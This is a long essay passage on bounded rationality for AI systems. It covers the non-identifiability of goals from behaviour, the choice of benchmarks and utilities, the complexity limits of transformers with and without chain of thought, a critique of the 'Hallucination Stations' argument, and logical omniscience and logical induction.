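The agent described earlier is right with probability 1 − 2^(−t) after t steps of thought. If each step carries a penalty of 0.1, it should stop after three. If it stops after one step instead, it is wrong half the time, but a penalty of 0.3 would make that the best choice, because a second step would add only 0.25 to its chance of being right. A penalty of 0.0007 would likewise justify ten steps. Stopping after t steps is optimal for any penalty between 2^(−t−1) and 2^(−t), so someone who can pick the penalty after seeing when the agent stopped can justify any stopping point.

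The same trick works with memory limits, the range of tasks and goals. If a judge chooses these after seeing the behaviour, almost any behaviour comes out as optimal, and we learn nothing about a system by calling it "rational given its limits". *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes a similar complaint from economics, which John Conlisk summarised in order to answer it. Critics feared that if economists were not held to optimising models, they would pile up ad hoc hypotheses that covered every fact and that no evidence could refute.

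Inventing a goal is even easier than inventing a penalty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a method that scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. These scores fit the observed behaviour perfectly and make it optimal, but they are not the agent's real rewards. They mix the reward for an action with the value of the situations it leads to, so they can give wrong predictions once the environment changes.

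### Why behaviour does not reveal a goal

Suppose a diner who can have salad or cake always orders salad. Two accounts fit:

- The diner prefers salad and picks the option they like best.
- The diner prefers cake and picks the option they like least.

Watching the diner choose from other menus doesn't help, because reversing both the preferences and the way of choosing leaves every choice the same.

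In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. They describe a person with two functions. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner p contains all of the person's skills, biases and limits, and it turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The machine observes only the policy, so any pair with p(R) = π fits the evidence. Every reward function can be made to fit every policy, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy.

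Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and found that this preference favours absurd accounts. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's. But some absurd pairs need only a few more lines than the policy. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. In another, the person plans perfectly and gets a reward of 1 for whatever they happen to do, which is the emptiness objection in its purest form. Reversing a realistic account, as in the diner example, adds little more than two minus signs to its program.

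Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account is longer than the absurd ones because it has to include the size of every bias. It would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Their measure of length depends on the programming language, and their proofs assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result in terms of information. A goal and a planner together contain more information than the behaviour they produce, so the behaviour can't determine both.

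Extra assumptions can help us choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman assumed that people may have false beliefs and may be too easily tempted by immediate rewards. Their program drew the same kinds of conclusions as human judges, although a small number of actions was often consistent with several sets of preferences.

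Knowing something about the planner may still not be enough to infer an agent's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero as it learns. In general, an observer can learn from its behaviour only which action it prefers in each situation, not how it ranks the others. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines agents that do not discount future rewards at a constant rate. Observing them does not reveal enough about their rewards to work out which policy would be best for them.

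None of this refutes bounded optimality. In Russell and Subramanian's scheme, whoever sets the problem supplies the utility function, so a judge doesn't have to infer it from behaviour. An engineer can also look up an AI system's memory, token cap and price per token, which nobody can do for a person. The result does undermine a judge who starts from the behaviour and works back to whatever goals and limits would make it right. A language model that gives short, poor answers might be a bad planner that aims at correct answers or a good planner that aims at brevity, and the judge can't tell which from the answers alone.

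### What to hold fixed

After choosing a utility function, a judge must still decide which rival programs to compare the system with. For a language model, the judge has at least three reasonable choices. If the judge fixes only the hardware, the rivals are all the networks that the chips could run. If the judge also fixes the network design, such as the number of layers and how they connect, the rivals differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the judge fixes the trained weights too, the rivals differ only in how the model is used, including the prompt, the number of reasoning tokens and the harness.

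The table gives invented scores for a system that gets 60 out of 100 on some set of tasks.

| Fixed | Free to vary | Best possible score | Is a system that scores 60 optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Design, weights, use | 85 | No |
| Hardware, design | Weights, use | 75 | No |
| Hardware, design, weights | Use | 60 | Yes |

Treating more of a system as fixed leaves fewer alternatives to compare it with, so the best possible score can only fall or stay the same. A system that is optimal for its hardware would therefore be optimal in all three rows. The system in the table does as well as its weights allow but falls well short of what its hardware allows.

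Which row is useful depends on what a person can change. A user who can change only the prompt and the settings learns from the bottom row that no such change will help. The developer learns from the middle row that better weights exist, though perhaps not whether any affordable training run would produce them.

Philosophers have a similar argument about people. We usually accept limited memory and slow processing as excuses for a bad judgement, but not overconfidence or unreliable rules of thumb, though all of these are limitations of human minds. Jennifer Carr argues that theorists of bounded rationality could always draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable excuses somewhere else. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, replies that we should hold fixed the agent's own cognitive architecture, meaning the features of its mind that stay constant over time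 and across kinds of task. This includes the capacity of a person's working memory, but not the beliefs currently held in it.

Thorstad defends this line with the principle that nobody ought to do what they can't. People can't change their architecture at the moment of choice, so their architecture counts as an excuse. Overconfidence doesn't, because the same architecture could have reached a more accurate opinion from the same evidence. He admits that the line isn't perfectly sharp, but neither is the line between culpable and innocent ignorance, which most philosophers accept. Carr also suspects that theories of bounded rationality rest on convention, meaning that a society could have adopted different rules that worked equally well. Thorstad answers that one can judge rules by how much accuracy or value they produce without being committed to conventionalism.

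His line is harder to draw in a language model. A deployed model's weights usually stay the same over time and across tasks, so by his test they are architecture. But they also store the model's facts and habits, including any habit of overconfidence, and he treats such habits in people as open to criticism. His test therefore favours the bottom row of the table, while the comparison with human habits favours the middle row.

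### Which tasks, and whose utility

A program is bounded-optimal only relative to the problems it is likely to face. Das accepts bounded optimality as the right goal for designers, but points out that an agent with many jobs can't devote much of its computation to any one of them. So the best program for all the jobs together may not be the best for any single job, even with the same resources.

A judge who chooses the mix of tasks can change which program ranks higher. Suppose one program writes 90 per cent of letters well and gets 70 per cent of sums right, while another manages 50 per cent of letters and 95 per cent of sums. If sums are a tenth of the work, the first program averages 88 per cent and the second 54.5, but if sums are nine-tenths of the work, the averages are 72 and 90.5. The ranking changes when sums make up about 62 per cent of the work, so a defender of the first program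 can excuse its poor arithmetic by adding letters to the test.

Das would test agents on the problems they would face if deployed in the real world. For a system already in use, that could mean using a sample of its actual requests. This works less well for a general-purpose model, because people change what they ask for as they find out what it can do.

The choice of utility function also matters, because the same behaviour can be optimal under one and a mistake under another. Suppose a model has an answer that is 30 per cent likely to be right. If a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. If a user loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, the guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the user would prefer the model to say that it doesn't know. The training objective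 may match neither, for example if it rewards answers that sound convincing to human raters.

Judging a system by its training objective is likely to excuse the most behaviour, since training adjusts a model towards whatever scores well on that objective. Armstrong and Mindermann objected to a similar way of judging people. They accept that resource rationality might in theory redefine many human biases as good uses of limited computation, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they say is certainly false.

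### Good procedures and bad acts

The bat-and-ball puzzle is a case of what Thorstad calls the problem of rational irrationality, in which a sensible procedure leads to an irrational act. This problem is one of his two paradoxes of bounded rationality. The other is the regress of deciding how to decide.

Another of his examples is a traveller who satisfices by taking the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes her reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. She would probably change her mind if someone pointed this out. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight accepted that it is sometimes rational to be irrational, when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, but Thorstad wants to avoid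 that conclusion.

Besides Simon's procedural rationality, which Thorstad rejects, one option is to lower the standard so that an act is right if it is good enough. Michael Slote defends this with the example of a home-seller who asks a satisfactory price although she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad replies that she is turning down free money, which she could at least give to charity.

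Thorstad's own solution is to judge the act and the procedure separately, each by whether there was a better option. He describes a mother who has to think constantly about food, bills and her children's schooling, and who takes out a loan she can't repay. She divided her attention as well as she could, but the loan was still a mistake. He thinks we should give at least as much weight to how she used her attention as to the loan itself. By the same reasoning, showing that a program is bounded-optimal may justify running it, but doesn't excuse each of its wrong answers.

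Separating the levels also deals with the regress. How to act, how to deliberate and how to choose a way of deliberating are different problems, and each can have its own best answer. A limited agent may face only the first few, because it has no real options at the higher levels.

### Turning an excuse into a prediction

Thorstad reports an explanation of why people in Simon's symbol-guessing experiment chose each option about as often as it turned up. Suppose a distant tree is 70 per cent likely to be a pine, and a person decides what to call it by drawing samples from their beliefs and going with the majority. With one sample, they say "pine" 70 per cent of the time and are right 58 per cent of the time. With three samples, they would be right about 61 per cent of the time. If the gain of three percentage points is not worth drawing two more samples, it is better to stop at one.

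This excuse is more convincing for the tree than for Simon's symbols, where the better rule was also the easier one. But it does predict that the habit will fade when people have more time or more at stake.

*Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) describes how researchers can build on such predictions, and compares their method to astronomy. Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity, and the discrepancy led them to discover Neptune in 1846. Cognitive scientists likewise work out the optimal behaviour for a task, look for a pattern in how people depart from it, and propose a limit that would produce the pattern. They then add the limit to the model and repeat the process. To show that the limit is not ad hoc, they must find that it also improves predictions of something other than the departures that suggested it.

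Research on how people sort objects into categories has only partly met this condition. The ideal method considers every possible grouping of the objects seen so far, which takes far too much computation. Adam Sanborn and colleagues found that people behave roughly as if they kept only one grouping at a time and chose it partly at random. In simulations by Thomas Icard, an agent that kept ten groupings did better than an agent that kept one. But keeping two helped so little that a penalty of 1 to 2 per cent of the payoff at stake would cancel the benefit. Icard suggested that people face a penalty at least that large. Fleig-Goldstein says that using this penalty to predict other behaviour is left to future research, so for now it explains little beyond why people fall short of the ideal method in this task.

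Falk Lieder and colleagues built a model of anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. In the model, people adjust their estimate away from the initial number but stop early to save effort. The model reproduces how anchoring gets stronger or weaker under different conditions. For example, paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring when they came up with the initial number themselves, but not when the experimenter supplied it.

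Many limits can usually explain the same departure from optimal behaviour. The psychologist John Anderson, who developed the original method in 1990, worried that adding limits would give researchers too much freedom, so he allowed only those that any physical agent must have. Later researchers model the limits people actually have. This is more realistic, but a researcher who responds to every departure by looking for another limit is assuming that people are optimal rather than testing it. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this because he values the assumption as a way to gather evidence about the mind. He thinks nobody can yet say whether human thought makes good use of its resources.

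### Fixing the terms first

The best reply to the objection that limits can excuse any behaviour is to fix the limits, the tasks and the utility independently, before looking at the behaviour. Before testing a language model, the judge would record the token cap and the price per token, draw the tasks from real requests, and write down the scoring rule. Separate runs of the same model can supply some of the limits. The judge would also list the alternatives to compare the system with, such as the same weights with twenty other prompts and stopping rules.

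Once the terms are fixed, the claim that an agent did as well as its limits allowed can be false. If the penalty is 0.1 a step, an agent that stops after one step gets 0.4 when it could have got 0.575, and its defenders can't then justify stopping by raising the penalty to 0.3.

Two judges who fix their terms in advance may still choose different rows of the table, and no measurement will show which of them is right. The test also usually can't prove that a system is optimal. A better rival shows that it isn't, but if none of the twenty rivals does better, an untried one still might. Das concedes that we often won't know whether a program is bounded-optimal. He would settle for the best known program, the one we would choose if we had to hand over our own decisions to a machine.

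Fixing the utility also doesn't reveal what the system itself is aiming at. A model that stops after one step may be bad at judging when more work would help, or training may have taught it to favour short answers. It loses 0.175 either way, but the developer would need a different remedy in each case. Changing the conditions and seeing how the behaviour changes can help distinguish the two explanations, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests for human subjects. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that even this works only if the developer assumes something about how the model turns aims into answers.

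## How hard is a task for a particular AI system?

To judge whether a system did as well as its limits allowed, we need to know how much computation the task takes, which depends on the system as well as the task. Someone who multiplies two 20-digit numbers on paper has to do 400 single-digit multiplications and add up the results. A computer does it in a tiny fraction of a second. A language model's chances of getting the answer right depend on whether it can write out the working or run code.

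### Five measures of difficulty

Computer scientists usually measure a task's difficulty by worst-case growth, which is how fast the number of steps for the hardest input of each size rises as inputs get larger. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² digit products, so doubling the digits quadruples the work. The growth depends on the method, and faster methods need only about n log n steps when the numbers are long. Worst-case growth also leaves out constant factors and doesn't show how hard any particular pair of numbers is to multiply.

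Some pairs of five-digit numbers are much easier to multiply than others. To multiply 99,999 by 73,481, one can subtract 73,481 from 7,348,100,000 to get 7,348,026,519. This shortcut does not work if the first number is 86,947. The difficulty of a single question is hard to define, because for any one question there is a short program that prints the right answer without calculating it. In practice, difficulty means difficulty for a particular method. Long multiplication, for example, takes 25 single-digit multiplications for either pair.

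The length of the solution is easy to count, but it can be a poor guide to the work. The product of two 20-digit numbers has at most 40 digits, a tenth of the number of digit products behind it. Splitting a very long number into its prime factors also has a short answer, yet no known method for ordinary computers finds it in a reasonable time. By contrast, a list of every 20-letter string of a's and b's has 1,048,576 lines, all of them trivial. (Some puzzles that researchers use to test reasoning models have long solutions of this kind.)

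The time people need for a task shows how much labour it would take without AI, and researchers use it as a scale for AI progress. But tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for machines. A calculator with a ten-digit display multiplies any two five-digit numbers equally fast, but it overflows on every pair of six-digit numbers, because even 100,000 × 100,000 has eleven digits. A person working by hand only has to do 36 single-digit multiplications instead of 25.

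The most direct measure is the system's own resource use, such as its tokens, tool calls, time or money. Low resource use may mean that the task was easy or that the system gave up, so we also need to know its accuracy. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, likewise assesses intelligence by the trade-off between resource use and accuracy. Some kinds of resource use don't vary with difficulty. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, report that a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, performs the same number of arithmetic operations, about 109 billion, on any 17-token prompt, whether it asks about renewable energy or for a number whose square is four times its double minus twelve.

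The table compares five ways of multiplying two n-digit numbers.

| Solver | What grows with n | What goes wrong first |
|---|---|---|
| Person with pencil and paper | About n² digit products | Slips and lack of time |
| Calculator with a ten-digit display | Almost nothing | Overflow at six digits |
| Model that answers at once | One pass per token of the answer | Wrong digits, from a length that depends on the model |
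| Model that writes out long multiplication | About n² steps of working | Slips, or the output cap |
| Model that runs code | The digits it has to copy | A copying error or a limit on the tool |

### Complexity classes

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question, such as "what is the product of these two numbers?", and an instance is that question with particular numbers filled in. A complexity class is a set of problems that machines can solve within some limit on time, memory or another resource, where the limit depends on the size of the instance.

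The class P contains the problems, such as multiplication, that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in at most about n^k steps for an input of size n and some fixed k. For an input of size 60, a method that takes n³ steps needs 216,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs more than 10^18, which would take about 36 years at a billion steps a second.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a salesperson may ask whether some tour of a set of cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Finding such a tour may be difficult, but anyone can check a proposed one by adding up the distances. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it.

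A problem is NP-hard if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would solve everything in NP in polynomial time. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, but many instances are easy. If the cities lie on a circle, the shortest tour goes round the circle. Twenty cities in general positions have about 6 × 10^16 possible tours, but Michael Held and Richard Karp published an exact method in 1962 that avoids comparing them all. For n cities, it needs on the order of n² × 2^n steps. That is about 420 million steps for twenty cities, which an ordinary computer can complete in seconds.

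These classes count total steps. For language models, the number of steps that have to happen one after another also matters. Computer scientists study this with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute a 0 or a 1 from their inputs. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. If all gates work as soon as their inputs are ready, depth determines how long the circuit takes.

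The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that count. For example, a gate might test whether at most three of its inputs are 1, which is false for the input 110011. Multiplication is in TC⁰ because a circuit can compute all the digit products at once and add them up in a fixed number of further layers. AC⁰ is defined the same way, but without the counting gates. Its circuits cannot solve parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, once the string is long enough.

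The class NC¹ allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of n but limits each gate to two inputs. The class L contains the problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n. Each class in the series AC⁰, TC⁰, NC¹, L, P contains the one before it. (This ignores a technical condition called uniformity, which requires that a simple procedure can generate the circuit for every input size.) Researchers have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, and they believe, but haven't proved, that P is larger than TC⁰.

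### What a single pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer processes every position in the text at the same time, and a mechanism called attention lets a position take in information from earlier ones. A longer text gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers, so information can go through only a fixed number of stages in one pass.

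In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem by proving that TC⁰ circuits can reproduce anything a transformer computes in a single pass. The theorem assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers, that it does not read its own output, and that the parts of the network between attention steps need little memory. It also assumes that each number inside the network has at most about log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits however long the text is, so they fall within this limit once the text is long enough.

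If P is larger than TC⁰, no single pass can solve every system of linear equations correctly, however well the model is trained. That limit depends on an unproved conjecture, but at least one other limit does not. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) narrowed the bound to a stricter form of TC⁰. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that this form excludes the permanent, a sum over all the ways to pick one entry from each row and column of a table. So a single pass can't compute the permanent for tables of every size.

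A model with less precise arithmetic can solve fewer problems. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) considered transformers that use a constant number of bits and round after every addition, as real hardware does. A single pass of such a transformer stays within AC⁰, so it can't solve parity for long enough strings.

These bounds don't fully explain how hard a task is for a transformer. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the 2022 theorem doesn't rule out doing it in one pass, yet transformers have trouble learning it. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to write out products of 12-digit numbers and tested it on 10,000 pairs. It predicted the digits at both ends of the product exactly, but was much less accurate on those in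 the middle.

They explain this by sensitivity, the number of input digits that would change the output if altered one at a time. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while a middle digit depends on nearly all of their digits. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin had earlier shown that only very finely tuned weights produce an output this sensitive, and that training rarely finds such weights. A single pass cannot solve a problem outside TC⁰ at every input length, and the models we can train may also fail on problems inside TC⁰.

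### What intermediate tokens add

Reasoning tokens, also called a chain of thought, let each pass build on the results of earlier ones. For parity, the chain can record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For the string 1011, the chain would be "odd, odd, even, odd", and each word depends only on the word before it and one new digit.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with T intermediate tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates. Their construction uses one token per gate. Suppose gate 3 reverses the first input and gate 4 tests whether gate 3 and the second input are both 1. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3. In the next pass, attention fetches that 1 and the second input, and the model writes 1 for gate 4. The chain can therefore be as deep as the circuit, even though each pass is shallow. The theorem holds even if each number is stored in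 a constant number of bits, but it allows different weights for each input length.

The length of the chain of thought matters a great deal. The table gives results from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) and their earlier result for a single pass. The middle column is only an illustration.

| Intermediate tokens | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What the model can solve |
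|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Only problems in L |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Everything a finite automaton can do, but nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal again assume numbers with about log n bits, where n includes the intermediate tokens. Their proofs of what the model can do also assume an idealised form of attention, which uses only earlier positions and gives equal weight to those it selects, and a slightly more flexible way of rescaling numbers between layers. The limits on what the model can do hold without these extra assumptions. They know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of intermediate tokens helps.

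These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Chains also seem to make learning easier. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better bound on learning parity with intermediate steps than without. Amiri and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits. The models succeeded at every length with a chain, but failed to generalise without one.

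Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, but Amiri and colleagues constructed a chain of thought that computes the whole product in about n log n steps. They also proved that the length of any chain that computes just the middle binary digit must grow at least in proportion to n. This lower bound covers the worst case in a simplified transformer where each attention head reads from exactly one position. It is an open question whether more realistic attention would allow much shorter chains that models can also learn.

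#### Does the text matter, or only the extra time?

A model also gets extra passes if it writes meaningless tokens such as dots. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that such tokens increase what a transformer can compute. With about log n bits per number, they let it solve every problem in TC⁰, but none outside it, because they add parallel work without adding depth. The dots carry no results from one pass to the next.

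*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to average accuracy. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If a model's chain is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model's accuracy can't exceed this ceiling, regardless of how it was trained.

They tested this with a task that asks for the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects, which has 60 possible answers. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as conjectured, a fixed-depth circuit can do no better than guess once the series is long enough. Small transformers solved every length from 8 to 128 with a chain of thought, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Transformers trained without a chain did well on short series but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers handled longer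 series.

The researchers also erased the chains of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, so we can't tell how much of the fall was unavoidable. Some of it may have come from asking models to answer in a way their training had not prepared them for.

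A total token count also doesn't fully describe the computation a model has done. *Let Me Think!* (2025) considers a problem about which points in a network are connected. One chain of thought of polynomial length can solve it, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than chance, assuming that TC⁰ does not contain all of L. A thousand chains of ten tokens use as many tokens as one chain of ten thousand, but none of the short chains can use another's results.

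### The "Hallucination Stations" argument

Sikka and Sikka draw a much stronger conclusion from the limits of a single pass. Attention over N tokens, each represented by d numbers, takes on the order of N² × d operations, and they treat this as the total computation for the whole model. They claim, as a theorem, that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

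Part of this is correct. One pass of Llama-3.2-3B over 17 tokens performs fewer than a trillion operations, so it can't execute a procedure that requires a trillion. For their proof, Sikka and Sikka cite Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns's time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that giving computers enough extra time lets them solve some problems they otherwise couldn't.

But that theorem doesn't show that any particular task needs the extra time. Adding the numbers from 1 to a trillion one by one takes about a trillion steps, but someone could get the same sum by multiplying a trillion by a trillion and one and halving the result. In one of their examples, Sikka and Sikka mistake the time a slow method takes for the time the task needs. They claim that a model cannot work out how many strings of k tokens one can form from a set of n, because listing them takes n^k steps. The count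 is n^k, which one can calculate without listing the strings.

Their example of matrix multiplication has a different problem. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications, but a prompt that contains both tables holds at least 2n² tokens. If n is 100, the method needs a million multiplications, while N² is at least 400 million before we multiply by d. So even by their own measure, a single pass has more than enough operations. (The measure also leaves out most of the work on short prompts. For the 17-token prompts, N² × d is only about 25 million over the model's 28 layers, against the 109 billion operations they measured.)

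Merrill and Sabharwal's results better explain the limits of a single pass, which performs a great many operations but can do only a few of them one after another.

#### Reasoning tokens

A model makes another pass for every token it writes, but Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning tokens help, mainly because the basic operation still has the same complexity and even a single step of the task might need more. They leave a more rigorous analysis to later work. But the theorems on intermediate tokens show that a transformer can divide any polynomial-time computation into steps small enough for one pass each. In principle, a model can therefore do an n³ task if it has suitable weights and can write enough tokens.

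They also argue that models have far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks, and cite experiments in which reasoning models fail on larger puzzles. A shortage of tokens is a real limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. But an operator can raise the token budget. No realistic budget is enough for tasks whose output is exponentially long, such as listing every string of 100 a's and b's, but these tasks are just as impossible for any other computer.

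#### Checking and tools

Sikka and Sikka extend the argument to agents that check each other's work. They argue that if a task takes n³ steps, checking the result generally takes at least as many. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to check whether matrix A times matrix B equals C. His method multiplies B by a random column of 0s and 1s, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times the same column. If C is wrong, the check catches it at least half the time, so ten independent checks miss an error less than once in a thousand. For n = 1,000, ten checks take about 30 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the textbook method.

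Their main example is more difficult. They say that, without using bounds or approximations, confirming that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest requires comparing it with about 10^17 others. No fast general method is known for confirming that a tour is the shortest, but for 20 cities the Held–Karp method makes those comparisons unnecessary.

An agent that can run code doesn't need to perform these steps in its own passes. It has to write a correct program and copy the data accurately, and an ordinary processor then performs the steps. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems may overcome the limits of a single model, but their theorem makes no exception for agents that have tools. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the task properly, so their theorem, even if true, would not show that the answers are wrong.

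### Why a growth rate does not settle a single case

The limits on transformers are asymptotic. They show that a given model must fail on some problem once the input is long enough, but they do not give the length. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their 2022 theorem leaves open whether a practical model can solve small instances of difficult problems. For example, there are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a large enough network could store the product of every pair and look up the right one in a single pass. A large enough network could do the same for any finite set of questions.

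Results about what models can do have the same weakness. A chain of n³ tokens counts as polynomial, but for an input of 1,000 tokens it would be a billion tokens long. Finding out whether a particular model can multiply 20-digit numbers requires testing it on them, with a stated budget and harness.

A wrong answer to a multiplication problem counts against the model's program only if a better program was available. One clearly was if the model had a code tool and guessed the digits anyway. There may not have been one if the harness didn't let the model write out intermediate steps or run code.

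## Must a limited system's beliefs be consistent?

A system can give answers that cannot all be true, even if nobody knows which of them is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* notes that we usually think it irrational for people to do this, and that we criticise people who miss the obvious consequences of their beliefs. Classical theories of rationality go further and require an agent to believe everything that its beliefs imply, however long the proof.

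### Logical omniscience

Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for the requirement that an agent know everything that follows from what it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that someone may know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing that there are infinitely many prime numbers, even though the axioms imply it.

Expected utility depends on probabilities, which impose the same requirement. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the digit is a 7, 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies the claim, so a perfectly rational agent must be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the agent must be just as sure of that. A person who hasn't done the calculation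 would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10 per cent, but the laws of probability rule this out.

No machine can be logically omniscient, because there are infinitely many logical truths, and in first-order logic, the standard language for mathematical proofs, no program can decide for every sentence whether it is one of them. In propositional logic, which only combines whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not", a program can always settle such questions with a truth table, which has one row for every combination of true and false. A set of beliefs is consistent if at least one row makes all of them true.

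The philosopher Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, complained that his colleagues had accepted highly idealised conceptions of rationality without much criticism. In a later book of the same title, he considered using a truth table to test whether a set of beliefs containing 138 independent propositions is consistent. The table would have 2^138 rows, or about 3.5 × 10^41. Even a computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish in twenty billion years.

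Many sets of beliefs can be checked much faster without a truth table. If the 138 beliefs are simple ones such as "it is raining" and "Paris is in France", we can see at once that they don't conflict. Programs called SAT solvers can often check thousands of linked propositions. But checking consistency is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for every set. Checking whether probabilities are consistent is at least as hard, because it includes the same problem. If an agent gives probability 1 to each of a hundred sentences, those probabilities are consistent only if all the sentences can be true together.

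Cherniak proposed that a minimally rational agent needs to make only some of the valid inferences from its beliefs. It may choose them by rules of thumb, including some that occasionally lead it to errors. Harman (1984) objected that the principles of logic are not rules for changing one's beliefs, an objection that would apply even to a machine with unlimited computation. Suppose you believe that your train is on time, and that if it is on time it is at the platform. If you then see no train there, you should give up one of those beliefs instead of concluding that the train is at the platform.

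Neither philosopher gives a measure of how much inconsistency is acceptable. Two mathematical theories are attempts to define more exactly what we can require of a limited reasoner.

### A market without easy profits

Suppose a forecaster gives 60 per cent to A and 60 per cent to not-A. For each statement, the forecaster will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader can sell the forecaster one ticket of each kind for $1.20 in total. Exactly one will pay out, so the trader makes 20 cents whether or not A is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss, as this one does for the forecaster, is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

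Their argument lets the trader use unlimited computation. Anyone who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can profit by betting against someone who thinks it is 10 per cent likely to be a 7, even if that person has reasoned well. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only traders whose strategies run in polynomial time.

In the model from "Logical Induction", a reasoner sets prices every day for statements in a formal language, and a slow theorem-prover announces new theorems. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. A reasoner that no polynomial-time trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

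For example, a reasoner might keep paying 30 cents for tickets that pay $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7, even as n increases, although about a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader could sell it a few tickets, wait for the theorem-prover to settle them, and then sell more. The trader would make about 20 cents a ticket on average, and could keep its total risk within a fixed limit by making small bets. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way indefinitely. If no efficient method predicts the digits, its price for later digits must approach 10 cents.

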